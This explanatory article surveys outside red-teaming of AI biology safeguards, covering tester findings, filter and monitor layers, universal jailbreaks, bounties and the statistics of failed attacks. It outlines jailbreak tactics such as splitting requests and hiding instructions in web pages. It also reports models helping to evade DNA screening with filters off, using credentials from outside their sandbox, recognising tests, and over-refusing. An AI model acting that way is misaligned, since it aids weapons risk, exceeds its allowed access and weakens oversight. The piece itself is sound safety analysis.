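| Tester considered the conversations unsafe | 110 |
| Tester considered them safe but wanted OpenAI to look | 69 |
| – of these, over-refusals | 25 |
| Total | 179 |
| Exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds | 16 |

The 16 serious findings are about 9% of the submissions, but this is not an attack success rate, because testers submitted only what seemed worth reporting and OpenAI gives no count of their failed attempts. Several submissions may also have exposed the same weakness.

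OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 16 it patched and how many it allowed. If it patched nearly all of them, the early safeguards had many gaps, whereas if it allowed nearly all of them, its rubrics and policy had different standards for what is dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy can conflict with experts' judgement, since experts don't fully agree on dual-use biology. It also says its policy errs towards refusing too much, but doesn't say what it did about the 25 over-refusals.

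### The safeguards that received the findings

OpenAI sorts biological content into weaponisation, high-risk dual-use help and low-risk general explanation. As a first safeguard, it trained the model to refuse all weaponisation requests and never to give detailed practical help with dual-use topics, much as in safe-completion training. OpenAI then tested the model on the testers' hardest prompts. Without any filters, the model responded safely to 87.9% of them, compared with 77.9% for the older o4-mini. It also responded safely to 96.9% of risky prompts that resembled real use.

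Two filters check the user's messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final answer. A fast classifier first looks for content about biology and catches 96.0% of it. A slower reasoning model then decides which category the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. On deliberately hard examples, including attacks that had succeeded against an earlier version, this monitor caught 83.8% of what it should have blocked, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless.

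A rough calculation shows why OpenAI uses several layers. The model alone gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the testers' prompts. If the filters' errors were independent of the model's, the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer and got it past both filters would be

$$0.121\times(1-0.960\times0.838)\approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4%. The real figure could be much higher, because wording that misleads the model may also mislead the monitor, which is a language model too. The three rates also come from different test sets.

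To stop repeated attempts, automated systems and human reviewers look for users who seek help with biological threats, and OpenAI can ban them or, in extreme cases, alert the police. OpenAI tested this by sending two days of the testers' traffic through the system. Every active tester was flagged for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts. That is a good result, but people who have permission to attack a product have little reason to hide. In *ChatGPT Agent*, AI Lab Watch doubts that bans will work, because users can open several accounts. OpenAI says it has measures against this but doesn't report how well they work.

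Anthropic has since blocked actual scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

OpenAI set up a repair team to handle attacks that people discover after launch. The team checks that an attack is reproducible and that the filters missed it. It can then patch the filters, update the policy and the safety tests, and decide whether the model needs more training.

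### What outside institutes found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, which an ordinary attacker would not see. Over four rounds of attacks and patches, starting with the older o3 model, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent.

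OpenAI reports that it patched all seven, and Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* adds that it did so before release. But OpenAI was still planning to give AISI the updated system for further testing. Knowing how many attacks each round produced would help. Four, two, one and none would suggest that attacks were getting hard to find, whereas one, two, two and two would suggest that a fifth round might find more. AI Lab Watch similarly objects that after the repairs nobody could tell how hard it was to find another weakness.

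FAR.AI, another outside tester, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three weaknesses that got past some of the safeguard layers but not all. It warned that the safeguards depended heavily on the monitor, which could become a single point of failure. It still considered the product more resistant to biological attacks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. OpenAI doesn't say whether it fixed these three weaknesses.

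The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had early access for biology testing, but OpenAI reports no separate findings from it. OpenAI later described a different project from that July, in which the centre's experts looked for security flaws in the company's agents.

### Blocking one prompt or fixing the class of failure

Suppose a tester finds that a model refuses a dangerous question but answers it when the user splits it across several innocent-looking messages. A developer could quickly block the reported wording, but splitting questions would still work on other topics. To fix the general problem, the developer needs safeguards that check the whole conversation.

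The best evidence that the repair is general would come from testing it with new prompts that use the same trick on different topics, written by people who don't know how the patch works. Harmless questions spread over several messages should still get answers, since a filter that blocks every long conversation would also stop the new prompts. Even if 20 new prompts all fail, the trick could still work up to 14% of the time, because an attack with that success rate has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

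A case from late 2026 shows why testers should also check each layer separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing OpenAI's new model with requests for help in evading the safety checks on DNA orders. With the filters on, every version refused every request. With the biology filters off, an early version refused only 2.1%, although previous models had refused all such requests. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but the user might have been able to apply that help to the dangerous sequence.

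SecureBio reported this on 30 October, four days after it got access. It received new versions on 6 November, and the updated model refused 100% of the requests with the filters off. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A test with the filters on would have missed the fault, which matters because attackers may get past the filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users. The retest shows that OpenAI fixed the behaviour on this benchmark, but different requests would be needed to show that the fix extends further.

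Developers can also measure how well a model resists many attacks at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How much this shows depends on whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar attacks. OpenAI says it reran jailbreaks from earlier tests, which checks whether repairs last, and attacked Astra with new automated ones, which checks whether the repairs generalise.

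A repaired product and its successors can still have undiscovered weaknesses. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for the later GPT-5.5. The jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

### What the 2026 system cards disclose

Unlike the ChatGPT agent tests, those in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) used outside biologists to help measure the model's abilities rather than to try to defeat its safeguards. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes the card's account of seven academics who supplied 21 unpublished experimental results, which OpenAI used to test whether the model could predict experimental outcomes. Another organisation, Sequitur Research, tested how much simulated laboratory work the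 model could do alone.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi also quotes OpenAI's statement in the card that it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries after finding that the models resisted jailbreaks less well. OpenAI doesn't say in that statement who noticed the problem or how large it was. SecureBio's finding might be related, but it concerned requests made without a jailbreak that the model should have refused.

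The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's September model, has separate sections on evaluations by two outside testers, AISI and Apollo Research. OpenAI says Astra handled difficult prompts from human red-teamers more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless requests.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names AISI, METR and Frontier Design as outside testers. Anthropic also disclosed that in 3.1% of more than 1,800 test scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the closed environment where it was supposed to stay, down from 39% for Mythos 5. An Anthropic manager told Hindustan Times that the company had tested the new models for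 longer and with new types of evaluation.

Anthropic has paid particular attention to over-refusal in biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring dual-use work such as virology. In early tests, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Confirming that also requires knowing what share of dangerous requests the new filters catch, because the drop in blocks doesn't show which requests are now allowed. If 90 of every 100 blocks had stopped harmless requests, removing 40 of those would be a clear improvement, but removing the 10 that stopped dangerous requests would be a serious failure.

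Neither OpenAI's sentence about jailbreak resistance nor Anthropic's list of testers shows how a particular finding was fixed. Outside reports can provide some of the missing information. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused over 90%.

Publishing the number of testers, their hours, and how many findings remain open would give an attacker little help. Companies have good reasons to withhold some other details. OpenAI kept parts of its 2025 safeguards report private because attackers could have used them, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. The ChatGPT agent card left out the testers' hours and the outcome of individual findings, although NTI's *Risky Business* praised it for its transparency. *What do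 model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that outsiders sometimes test models under severe time pressure, and argues that fuller public reports would let more experts improve the methods.

### How developers find outside testers

Gray Swan runs the Arena, an online platform where people compete to break AI models' rules. In October 2026, it relaunched the platform with a $300,000 contest funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as web pages. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for misleading models.

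An open contest can find such people, whom a search by qualifications would miss. But attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots, and Gray Swan's chief executive says fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The company therefore offers beginners' challenges and certificates, and invites the best contestants to work on tests for clients. It also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements.

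In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) introduced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which looks for testers by working with universities, researchers and regional experts. A regional expert may recognise a harm that depends on local language or politics, which a skilled attacker from elsewhere could easily miss. Biological red teaming needs a similar mix of expertise, because someone who can defeat a filter may not know whether the resulting answer is dangerous.

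### Incentives and disclosure

How a developer pays testers affects what they look for. After launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI offered a bounty for attacks on its biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to answer all ten test questions with a single jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success. These terms suit the search for universal jailbreaks, but someone whose method worked on six questions might do better to keep refining it than to report it. The scheme also offered nothing for finding over-refusals.

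Participants had to sign an agreement that kept all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential. This stops dangerous methods from spreading, but it also prevents testers from saying publicly that they think a fix is inadequate. A safer compromise would be to let testers publish the type of failure and whether it still occurs, after the developer has had time to fix it.

SecureBio could publish its GPT-6.2 findings two weeks after the release, and says it kept control of its methods. In November 2026, OpenAI also announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. These rules matter because an organisation that depends on a developer for access may hesitate to criticise it.

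### When a test finds nothing

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent would help people without a background in biology answer written questions about producing two dangerous biological agents. Participants took two quizzes and had an hour for each. They used only ordinary resources such as search engines for one quiz, and had ChatGPT agent as well for the other.

| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT agent (%) | Average score with it (%) |
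|---|---|---|
| First agent | 44.7 | 50.5 |
| Second agent | 37.8 | 36.9 |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, 0.6 standard deviations, and found no evidence of one. The results make an effect that large unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. If the groups are treated as independent, the approximate 95% interval for the first quiz runs from scores 3 percentage points lower with the product to 15 points higher. An hour-long quiz is also a poor stand-in for the weeks or months that OpenAI thinks an attacker would need.

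Safety tests that find no successful attacks have a similar limit. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, which is enough for an attacker who keeps trying. The attempts also have to resemble a real attacker's, because failed prompts from people who don't know the subject would be little reassurance about a determined specialist.

While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent's knowledge, the product apparently stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores fell below o3's. A tester who hadn't noticed the change could have underestimated the product's knowledge.

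Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic therefore also monitors models during training, reviews transcripts from internal use and studies the models' inner workings. More tests of the same kind won't show whether a model behaves more cautiously when it suspects a test.
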